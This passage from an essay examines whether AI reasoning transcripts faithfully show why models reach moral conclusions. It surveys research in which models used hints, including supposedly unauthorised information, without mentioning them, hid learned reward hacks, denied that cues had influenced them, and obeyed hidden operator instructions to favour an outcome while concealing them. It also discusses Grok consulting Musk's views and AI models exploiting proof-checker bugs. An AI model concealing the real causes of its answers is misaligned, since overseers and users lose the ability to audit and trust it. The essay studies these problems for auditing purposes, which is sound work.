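That is a good argument against showing raw transcripts to every user, but a company could still keep them and give them to an auditor in confidence. The audit could create the same problem, though, if developers trained models to produce transcripts that auditors approve of. Approval would soon mean very little, so developers would have to keep the auditors' verdicts out of training.

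### Runs that nobody reports

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question can lead to different transcripts and different verdicts. An operator can keep asking until it gets an answer it likes. If the adviser recommends growth in 30 percent of runs, ten runs have about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one such recommendation. The operator could publish that transcript in full, along with the instructions and the name of the model, and every word would be genuine. But readers would not learn that most runs probably did not recommend growth.

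Medicine has had this problem with clinical trials. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues checked which of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator had been published in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those had been published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 had never been published and 11 had been published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who carefully read every published paper would still have greatly overestimated how well the drugs worked. Leading medical journals now refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients.

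An operator could register a moral question in advance, as researchers register drug trials, stating how many times it will run the model and how it will combine the answers. This would be harder to enforce than trial registration. A drug trial involves hundreds of people who know it took place, whereas a run may cost a few cents and leave no trace outside the provider's logs. The provider would have to confirm the number of runs, and its billing records could help.

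First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, shows why costs are informative. In its October 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The finished proofs alone would not show how much work went into them. The project published its complete record, including the problems, human and AI solutions, source code, referee reports, costs and system logs. It also published the failures, including a full set of submissions from one system, all with major errors.

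Operators discard some runs for innocent reasons, such as a software crash or a mistyped question. They could keep those runs too and note why they set them aside.

### Hidden instructions and changing models

An operator's instructions can affect what the model writes down as well as what it concludes. The AI Security Institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Ifeng reports that recent models do this better than earlier ones, although they still have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit requests and gave no data on how often such omissions occur in ordinary use. But an operator could make such a request, telling the adviser to favour growth and never mention the instruction. Instructions can also remove the transcript entirely. For the separate estimate for Astra, researchers told the model to give the final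 answer first and use no scratch space, and it wrote no reasoning.

A model's name is not enough to identify it either, because companies update their models and train different versions differently. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text of some models during reinforcement learning, against its own policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected transcripts had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. An auditor who knew only that a transcript came from "GPT-5.4" or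 "GPT-5.5" would need to find out which version produced it and whether OpenAI had graded that version's reasoning during training.

### What a complete deposit would contain

Operators and developers could supply most of what is missing, except for unwritten computation, by keeping better records. If the developer preserves the exact model, researchers can run it again and record every number inside it, but they cannot yet reliably turn those numbers into reasons. Developers can, however, disclose roughly how much unwritten computation a model can do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, a measure Redwood Research describes as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it out. Outside evaluators would verify the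 reports. They could do this without seeing the models' designs by interviewing employees, who could also alert them to false statements by the company.

For a moral conclusion that other people are supposed to rely on, a complete deposit would contain:

1. The exact question, and everything else the model received with it, including the operator's instructions, documents, earlier conversation and saved notes.
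2. The exact version of the model and its settings, with a preserved copy that an auditor can run.
3. What the developer knows about the model's training that bears on the question, including how it scored moral answers and whether it ever graded the reasoning text.
4. The raw transcript, together with any summary that outsiders saw.
5. Every tool call with its full result, copies of the web pages the model used, and the transcripts of any other models that contributed.
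6. The plan for the runs, registered in advance, and all the runs that followed, with costs, the provider's confirmation of their number, and a reason for each one that the operator set aside.
7. The final answer as the model wrote it, with any changes that people made before using it.
8. An independently verified estimate of how much the model can do without writing, preferably from tasks that resemble the question.
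9. The names of the people who wrote the instructions, chose the model and adopted the conclusion, in a dated record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

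## Whether transcripts state the real reasons

An auditor with a complete deposit could see what went into the model and what came out, but not whether the considerations in the transcript decided the answer. Researchers usually test this by changing something about a question, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether the transcript mentions what they changed.

### Planting a hint

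In the hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in favour of one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the transcript mentions the hint. If the model switches in 200 runs and mentions the hint in 50 of them, its faithfulness score is 25 percent.

In tests Anthropic reported in April 2025, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one to reach its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Some prompts said that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, and some contained the answer in fake metadata. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude scored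 41 percent and R1 scored 19 percent. In most of these cases, someone reading the transcript would not have learned that the model had used information it wasn't supposed to have.

Transcripts that left out the hint were on average considerably longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the settings fewer than 2 percent of their transcripts disclosed it. The transcripts often contained arguments for the wrong answer. An AI adviser that had learned to follow its operator's preference for growth might likewise write a long argument for growth without mentioning the operator.

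Scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a repeat of the test in which R1 scored 74.8 percent. It suggests that the hints were more explicit, that R1 may have changed since the earlier test, and that the AI judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledging the hint.

The gap between 39 and 74.8 percent matters to an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a transcript. Suppose a hidden instruction decided 20 percent of an adviser's recommendations, and no transcript attributes a recommendation to an instruction that made no difference. If transcripts reveal the instruction in 39 percent of the cases it decided, a clean transcript lowers the chance that it decided the recommendation from 20 percent to about 13 percent. If they reveal it in 74.8 percent of those cases, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The auditor would have to test that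 adviser with similar questions and instructions to find out which figure is closer.

Reasoning models seem to disclose more than ordinary language models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they mention cues significantly more often, even after allowing for false positives. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, when the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7 percent and the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9 percent.

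The same work questions which runs should count. In 67 to 76 percent of cases, the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue, and earlier researchers had treated these transcripts as faithful. Many of them don't mention the cue either. A record of causes can leave out a cue that had no effect, but an auditor would still like to know that the model noticed it and set it aside, just as a court would want to hear about a bribe the judge turned down.

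*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a transcript can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Counting every omission as unfaithful assumes that a network's computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps, and it may not have that form. This is a fair defence of transcripts against the charge that they are deceptive. It is less help to an auditor, who needs to know about a hint that changed the answer whether or not omitting it counts as unfaithful.

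Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios were somewhat contrived and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down its real reasons, though in Anthropic's tests faithfulness was lower on the harder questions.

### Asking the question both ways

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Their 4,834 pairs of questions covered facts such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. A model that answers yes to both questions or no to both has contradicted itself.

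One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no, correctly, and one transcript gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 63 percent of the time. One of those transcripts gave the reason that places so far apart cannot meaningfully be south of each other. Someone who read only one of the transcripts might find nothing wrong with it.

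Models sometimes contradict themselves by chance, so the researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general tendency to say yes or no to questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs among the 15 models, at 13.49 percent. The rate was 0.37 percent for R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

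This result can't be compared directly with Claude's 25 percent on the hint test, which looks much worse, because the two tests count different cases. The hint test counts only runs in which the hint changed the answer, while the reversed-question test counts every pair, including those where the model had no bias to report. Claude could rarely favour yes or no and still usually fail to mention a hint that had affected it.

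Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have another explanation, since reversing a question could lead a model to recall different facts and reason honestly from them. That could explain why a model gave a film two different release dates, but not why models kept the facts the same and changed their argument in a median of 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs.

An official could test the growth adviser by asking whether the larger population would be better and, in a separate session, whether the smaller one would be. If the adviser said yes to both, appealing first to total welfare and then to average welfare, the official would know that neither principle had settled the matter. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in subjective matters, where several arguments may be valid. The test would also miss the bias of an adviser instructed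 to favour growth, because its answers, yes to the first question and no to the second, would be consistent.

In another experiment, the researchers looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which a certain equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the transcript contained no such examination. Mathematicians can spot the gap because they know what a proof requires. Gaps would be much harder to identify in a moral transcript where the model claimed to have weighed every perspective.

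### The reasons models give in moral dilemmas

Most studies of moral transcripts look at the kinds of reasons models give, which is easier than finding out whether those reasons produced the answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. The models reasoned step by step before choosing in some runs and explained their choice afterwards in others. Another AI model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, half of them about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and half about duties, such as treating everyone equally.

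Duties featured more in the reasoning before a choice than in the explanations after it. The paper's abstract describes the earlier reasoning as favouring duties and the later explanations as favouring outcomes, but the average difference is smaller than that suggests. About 53 percent of the reasons before a choice concerned outcomes, compared with about 62 percent afterwards.

The experiment can't show that models decide on grounds of duty and then justify their choices by outcomes, because the reasoning and the explanations came from separate runs with different instructions. The models also chose differently in the two sets of runs. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. So the explanations that appealed more to outcomes were often given for choices to save fewer people, perhaps because the taxonomy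 also counts a person's future contribution to society as an outcome.

A better test would be to ask a model to explain a choice it had just reasoned through, and compare the explanation with the transcript. There is already some reason to trust the transcript more than the explanation. Across the models in Samway's study, the reasons given before a choice were more closely related to the choice than the reasons given afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted an outrageous reason in models' transcripts, and the models usually acted on it but rarely disclosed it when asked.

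*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for mismatches between models' justifications and their choices. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife. AI judges classified more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles. The judges placed 86 percent of the answers in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues put only about 20 percent of people.

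Some models' choices seemed to belong to a lower stage than their justifications. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large reasoning models such as R1. Across all the models, justifications and choices broadly matched, with a score of 0.61 on a correlation-like measure that runs from 0 to 1.

This is weak evidence that the justifications were unfaithful. No human checked the judges' classifications, and some of the published figures conflict. One passage gives the models' divergence from the human pattern as roughly 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60. It is also unclear how a choice could belong to a stage. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because someone at any stage might think Heinz should or shouldn't steal the drug.

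An auditor learns more from how little the answers varied across dilemmas. The average stage was only a third of a stage higher on the highest-scoring dilemma than on the lowest. If a model writes about dignity and universal rights whatever the question, an auditor can learn little from its answer about what decided a particular case.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) examined how moral reasoning changes from one step to the next. They gave GPT-5 and two open-weight models 1,200 moral scenarios. For each reasoning step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian duty and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points changed in 55 to 58 percent of transitions between consecutive steps, and it stayed the same throughout in fewer than 18 percent of the transcripts.

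Some of this movement came from the study's design. The prompt required exactly four steps, and all three models became more utilitarian at the third, which asked for an evaluation "from multiple perspectives". The leading theory at each step also averaged fewer than 30 of the 100 points, and an even split would have given each theory 20, so a small change in the scores could produce a new leader.

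Changing moral theories partway through does not make a transcript unfaithful either. A careful person might consider the consequences of breaking a promise and then ask whether the other party has a right to have it kept. Huang and colleagues interpret the changes as organised deliberation. Human annotators judged 94 percent of the changes they saw to be logically justified, though the scoring model rated most as lacking an explicit justification. In a smaller experiment, forcing models to use a single theory reduced their agreement with the benchmarks' answers from 61 to 53 percent.

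Frequent switching between moral theories may still be a warning sign. Huang and colleagues tried to talk two of the models out of their judgements, using 20 transcripts that had stayed with one theory and 20 that had not. The models changed their judgement in 68 percent of attempts in the first group and 88 percent in the second. If a model abandons its conclusion that easily, the conclusion probably did not depend on the argument in the transcript.

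### Pushing a moral choice in both directions

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, came closer to a hint test for moral questions. They asked models from five families which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They added a cue favouring one group and, in separate runs, the same cue favouring the other. The cue might be the user's own preference, a supposed survey, an emotional appeal, or three examples of choices that favoured the group. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points. Repeating the questions without a cue changed the results by about 1 point.

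Testing cues in both directions revealed effects that testing only one would have missed. GPT-5.2 with reasoning chose the old over the young 42 percent of the time. This fell to 16 percent when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also fell, to 29 percent, when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. About 18 percent of the statistically significant effects in these life-and-death choices went against the cue.

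The researchers compared the size of each cue's effect with how the transcripts treated the cue. Effects tended to be larger when the transcripts mostly described following the cue, and the median effect was zero when they mostly described rejecting it. An auditor could therefore have learned something about what influenced the models by reading many transcripts. But in individual cases, a cue could have a strong effect even when the transcripts did not mention it. Some of these cases were probably due to chance, since each comparison used only about eight responses with the cue and eight without.

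The transcripts also helped to explain some puzzling results. When a cue backfired, the model had often written about fairness or discrimination. For instance, it might choose nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid favouring a nationality. Turning reasoning on did not make models more sensitive to social pressure, and often made them less so, but it made them far more sensitive to the three examples. In their transcripts, models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. An operator who wanted to steer a moral adviser might therefore do better with a few slanted examples than with an open request, but a careful reader might also notice the steering in the transcript.

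Blandfort and colleagues also asked models, after some of the choices, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had done so. In 78 percent of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference. These denials were answers to a follow-up question, so they are stronger evidence that later explanations are unreliable than that transcripts are. Many of the denials may have been true. If a cue raises the share of choices in favour of the young from 58 to 71 percent, most of those choices would probably have been the same without it.

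Most of the cues in this audit were relevant to the choice, since a model could reasonably take into account what the user wants. The audit also tested irrelevant cues, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. These usually had less than half the effect, but some still influenced the choice. Adding a false sum to the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor by about 11 percent, even with reasoning turned on. A transcript is very unlikely to give the sum as a reason. The model may be unable to report such an influence, much as the philosophers did not know that the order of the cases mattered.

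### Explanation or scratchpad

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that transcripts cannot serve as explanations without further checks. For a transcript to be faithful, they require that its reasoning be sound, that the conclusion causally depend on that reasoning, and that the transcript disclose all the relevant causes. To meet the last condition, the transcript must give enough insight into how the model handled the task, but it need not describe every internal computation.

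Barez and colleagues describe a transcript in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then a few lines later adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. The final answer is correct, but it cannot have come from the calculation as written. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, and they think this encourages misplaced trust in fields such as medicine and law. They propose keeping transcripts for communication but adding causal tests before anyone relies on them as explanations.

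METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, has a more favourable view. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) argues that most safety work does not need perfect faithfulness. It recommends thinking of a transcript more as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan than as a story about its reasoning. If the model needs the scratchpad for a task, the scratchpad should reveal a good deal about how the model did it.

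To test this, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the transcript almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Models could use Anthropic's hints, such as "the answer is A", without writing out any reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

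Barez and METR disagree more about what transcripts are for than about the evidence. An incomplete transcript may be enough to catch misbehaviour, but not to certify a moral conclusion. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that transcripts are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

### Which side moral questions fall on

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines "soft reasoning" problems, including commonsense and analytical ones. Writing out a chain of thought often improves performance on these problems only slightly. The model's answer may already be fixed before the reasoning is written, so that the reasoning only justifies it, or the reasoning may influence the answer without improving it.

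The result depended on the kind of model. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger reasoning model, relied heavily on their transcripts and frequently changed their initial answers. Full reasoning models were more likely to be correcting a mistake when they changed an answer. So a transcript can affect the answer even on soft problems, but an auditor can't assume that it did in a given case.

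Moral dilemmas look more like soft problems than like METR's clues, since a model can usually give a verdict in one word. But reasoning first does change the verdicts. The models in Samway's study saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before choosing, and Blandfort and colleagues found that models chose the larger group 97 percent of the time with reasoning and 82 percent without. These results count against the idea that moral transcripts always justify a decision the model has already made, but they don't prove that the stated arguments changed the verdicts, since extra text can help a model whatever the words mean.

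A long inquiry in which each revision of a principle depends on the one before would be closer to METR's cases. This is more encouraging for people who hope AIs will do sustained moral thinking than for people who want quick verdicts.

Yet METR's result concerns how difficult the clue was to use, and a difficult question can come with an influence that is very easy to use. Suppose the growth adviser writes a hundred pages comparing theories of population ethics. It may need every page to keep track of the theories, and the transcript may record the comparison accurately. But an instruction to favour growth is simple to follow. The adviser could do so by being slightly more generous to one side at each step, without ever writing the instruction down. The length and difficulty of the inquiry would then be good evidence that the argument influenced the conclusion, but not that it was the only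 influence.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Transcripts sometimes expose a cause that nobody was testing for. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok*, a blog post, that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The question did not mention Musk, but Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.

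The visible reasoning even included a motive. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes this line from a screenshot: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." A one-word answer would not have shown this. Readers could object to a specific step, and others could check it by asking Grok the same question.

A few days later xAI acknowledged the problem in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. According to the company, when a user asked for Grok's opinion, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had none. Because it was made by xAI, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, to align itself with them. xAI changed Grok's instructions and published the details. Outsiders found a suspect step and the people responsible corrected it, much as an audit should work.

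The discovery also owed a lot to luck. Grok either had not learned Musk's views or did not rely on what it had learned, so it had to search for them, which left a trace. If training had given it those views, it could have answered without searching. The correction has the same weakness, because if Grok stops searching for Musk's opinions, a reader cannot tell from that alone whether it has also stopped favouring them.

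### Training models to write informative transcripts

Developers might be able to make transcripts more faithful through training, but rewarding correct answers alone has not been enough. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so to mention hints more often. On two sets of questions, its faithfulness scores at first rose by 63 and 41 percent from their starting values, then levelled off at scores of 28 and 20 percent despite much more training.

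A more direct method is to reward a model for writing transcripts that reveal its answer. A second model could read the transcript with the answer removed and try to predict it, and the first model would get a higher reward when the prediction was right. This would discourage the empty or nearly empty transcripts that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, because they would contain too little for the second model to predict the answer. It should also discourage a model from writing an even-handed discussion and then giving a verdict that doesn't follow from it.

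But a rationalisation can make the answer very easy to predict. Suppose the adviser recommends growth in half of its runs. Without the transcript, the second model can only guess, and will be right about half the time. If it reads a one-sided case for growth, it will be right nearly every time, even if the adviser was following an instruction and made up the case afterwards. The adviser would get the full reward without disclosing anything about what caused its recommendation.

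A reader can catch this only if the transcript also helps them predict what the model would say if the question were different. If the adviser admits following an instruction to favour growth, the reader can predict that the recommendation may change without it. If the adviser mentions only total welfare, the reader will expect the same recommendation and will sometimes be wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2026 method of this kind, Counterfactual Simulation Training, which raised monitors' accuracy by 35 percentage points. They also cite a method that trains models to acknowledge the cues that influence them, which cut the share of influences going undetected from 88 to 6 percent.

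These are large improvements, and rewarding a model when readers predict correctly avoids part of the problem with training models to please auditors. The reader's opinion of the transcript doesn't affect whether the prediction is right, so a model cannot earn the reward just by sounding thoughtful. It might still learn to say that every cue it sees influenced it, even cues that made no difference, so developers would also need to penalise false admissions.

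The developer also has to decide what to vary. They can easily run the same moral question with and without an operator's instruction, with the user's opinion reversed, or with the cases in a different order. A model could learn to report the effects of all these changes accurately and still have a bias from its training data that affects every version of the question equally. That bias would not make any prediction fail, so the training would not teach the model to disclose it.

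## Checking the moral argument itself

An auditor who cannot find out what caused a model's conclusion can still check whether the argument in the transcript supports it. Mathematicians already accept results from AI systems on this basis. They don't know how the system came up with a proof, and in some cases nobody has read the whole proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Lean's users certified it the next day.

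*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists what they had to establish to verify Alpöge's proof. The formal statement had to express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in Mathlib rather than a similar-looking one. Finally, several proof checkers accepted the proof.

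Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. One independent checker examined the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems rely on and found no errors. It took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest in most audits, but it matters little here because anyone can run the same checkers without Claude, and Rubinstein published the scripts.

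Mathematicians have verified the proof much more thoroughly than they understand it. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

### Why a small checker is enough

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must apply one of a fixed set of rules, so checking a step takes no insight, though finding the proof can be far harder. Similarly, it is tedious to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but easy to confirm that 89 and 97 do.

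Lean accepts a theorem only if its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts the proof. The kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, so people need to trust only the kernel, even if the system that wrote the proof is enormous, unreliable or dishonest.

The kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Breitner went further and wrote a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

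### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have argued about unread proofs since the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer ran for over a month to check 1,834 cases. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could work through the proof and check each step. Duede and Davey (2024) explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Tymoczko thought anyone who accepted the theorem was also relying on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. People can learn that only from experience, so he concluded that knowledge of the theorem was empirical.

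Mathematicians have since accepted proofs that are much harder to survey. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a 2016 proof of almost 200 terabytes that a program checked and nobody read.

Duede and Davey reject Tymoczko's conclusion and follow the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning can use it without first testing whether their memory is reliable. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at every stage, so it was carrying out their own reasoning for them. This isn't true of a neural network, because nobody knows what procedure it follows. But Duede and Davey argue that a transparent proof checker makes up for this, even if the proof is too complex for any human to check.

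Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. People could reasonably believe the genius because of a good track record, though Duede and Davey would not call that mathematical knowledge. People have less reason to believe an AI that gives moral advice without a checkable argument, because there is no agreed way to judge whether its earlier answers were right.

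### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

The philosopher Alan Gewirth believed that reason alone could establish a basic moral principle. According to his Principle of Generic Consistency, anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they accept that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. His argument starts from the agent's point of view. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Every other agent can reason the same way, so I must accept that they have the right too.

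Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated this argument into Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Isabelle can verify the entire proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. Another program showed that the axioms do not contradict one another by constructing a model with one individual and two possible worlds. The proof would show little without this check, because in most logics anything follows from contradictory axioms.

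Isabelle confirmed that the principle follows from the axioms. But Gewirth's stated premises were not enough, and the comments in the source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, explain which assumptions the researchers had to supply. The main ones are:

1. If a purpose is good for an agent almost by definition, and is possible, then the agent ought to pursue it.
2. If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. This changes Kant's principle that "ought implies can" into "ought implies ought to can".
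3. Being an agent is an essential property of anyone who is one.
4. Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state of affairs is not actually possible.

Much of the argument depends on the first assumption. Gewirth has to get from what an agent values to what ought to happen, and an opponent can reasonably doubt that anyone's valuing something creates an obligation. The formal version includes this step as an axiom. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried to keep it modest, and describe it as the weakest premise they had found that would make the proof work. Beyleveld (2011), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". The computer proof gives sceptics no new reason to change their minds, but it does show which sentences they could deny. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller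 wanted to show that a computer could handle an ethical theory this complex, not to defend Gewirth.

The fourth assumption implies that if an incurable disease makes well-being impossible for someone, somebody must be interfering with that person. The proof uses this axiom to get from "my freedom and well-being ought to be possible" to "nobody ought to interfere with them". Isabelle takes the axiom as given, so a human reader has to notice that it does not match what people mean by interference.

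### From mere addition to the repugnant conclusion

Most moral arguments start from judgements that many people share instead of trying to derive ethics from reason alone. Derek Parfit's mere addition argument, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a good test for a checker because it is short, its premises seem hard to deny, and many people find its conclusion unacceptable. It compares three populations, which might have these numbers:

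| Population | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

The welfare scale is the same as before, so the extra people in A+, at 4, have lives worth living. Three premises lead from A to B:

1. A+ is at least as good as A. The original 100 people are just as well off, and the others are glad to be alive.
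2. B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, more welfare in total and on average, and no inequality.
3. If one population is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

It follows that B is better than A. The same reasoning applies to B: adding 200 people at 40 percent of B's level, then putting everyone at 80 percent of it, gives 400 people at 6.4. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people at about 1.07. After twenty there are about 105 million people at 0.12, which the premises imply is better than 100 people at 10. The general result, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, is that for any population with excellent lives, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

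Formalising the argument exposes a gap. Parfit's first premise was that A+ is *not worse* than A, which sounds the same as "at least as good" but is weaker, because some things may be neither better, worse nor equally good. The weaker premise supports only the claim that B is not worse than A, and the argument can't be repeated, because "not worse than" does not carry over across comparisons. A job in music may be no worse than a job in law, and the law job no worse than the same music job with slightly higher pay, yet the first music job is clearly worse than the better-paid one. A checker would reject the repeated argument until somebody strengthened the premise. Michael Huemer did so in a 2008 defence of the repugnant conclusion by supposing that the original people also gain a little, which makes it harder to deny that the change is an improvement.

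With the stronger premise, a checker would confirm that the conclusion follows, and therefore that at least one premise is false if the repugnant conclusion is false. It is consistent to accept the conclusion or to reject a premise, and philosophers have done both. Huemer accepts the conclusion. Larry Temkin has questioned the third premise, and people who care about average welfare reject the first because the average falls from 10 to 7.

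Others reject the first premise by counting only welfare above some critical level. If that level is 5, A scores 500, A+ scores 400 and B scores 600. A+ is then worse than A, but B is still better than A, so someone can reject the argument and still accept its first result. The next population, 400 people at 6.4, scores only 560, so the growth should stop at B.

The growth adviser from the earlier example could use the same proof. It could start with 10 million people at 8, add 10 million at 1, and then put everyone at 5, which is higher than the average of 4.5. Given the three premises, the larger population is better than the smaller one. Checking the proof would not reveal the adviser's instruction to favour growth.

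### Definitions and weights

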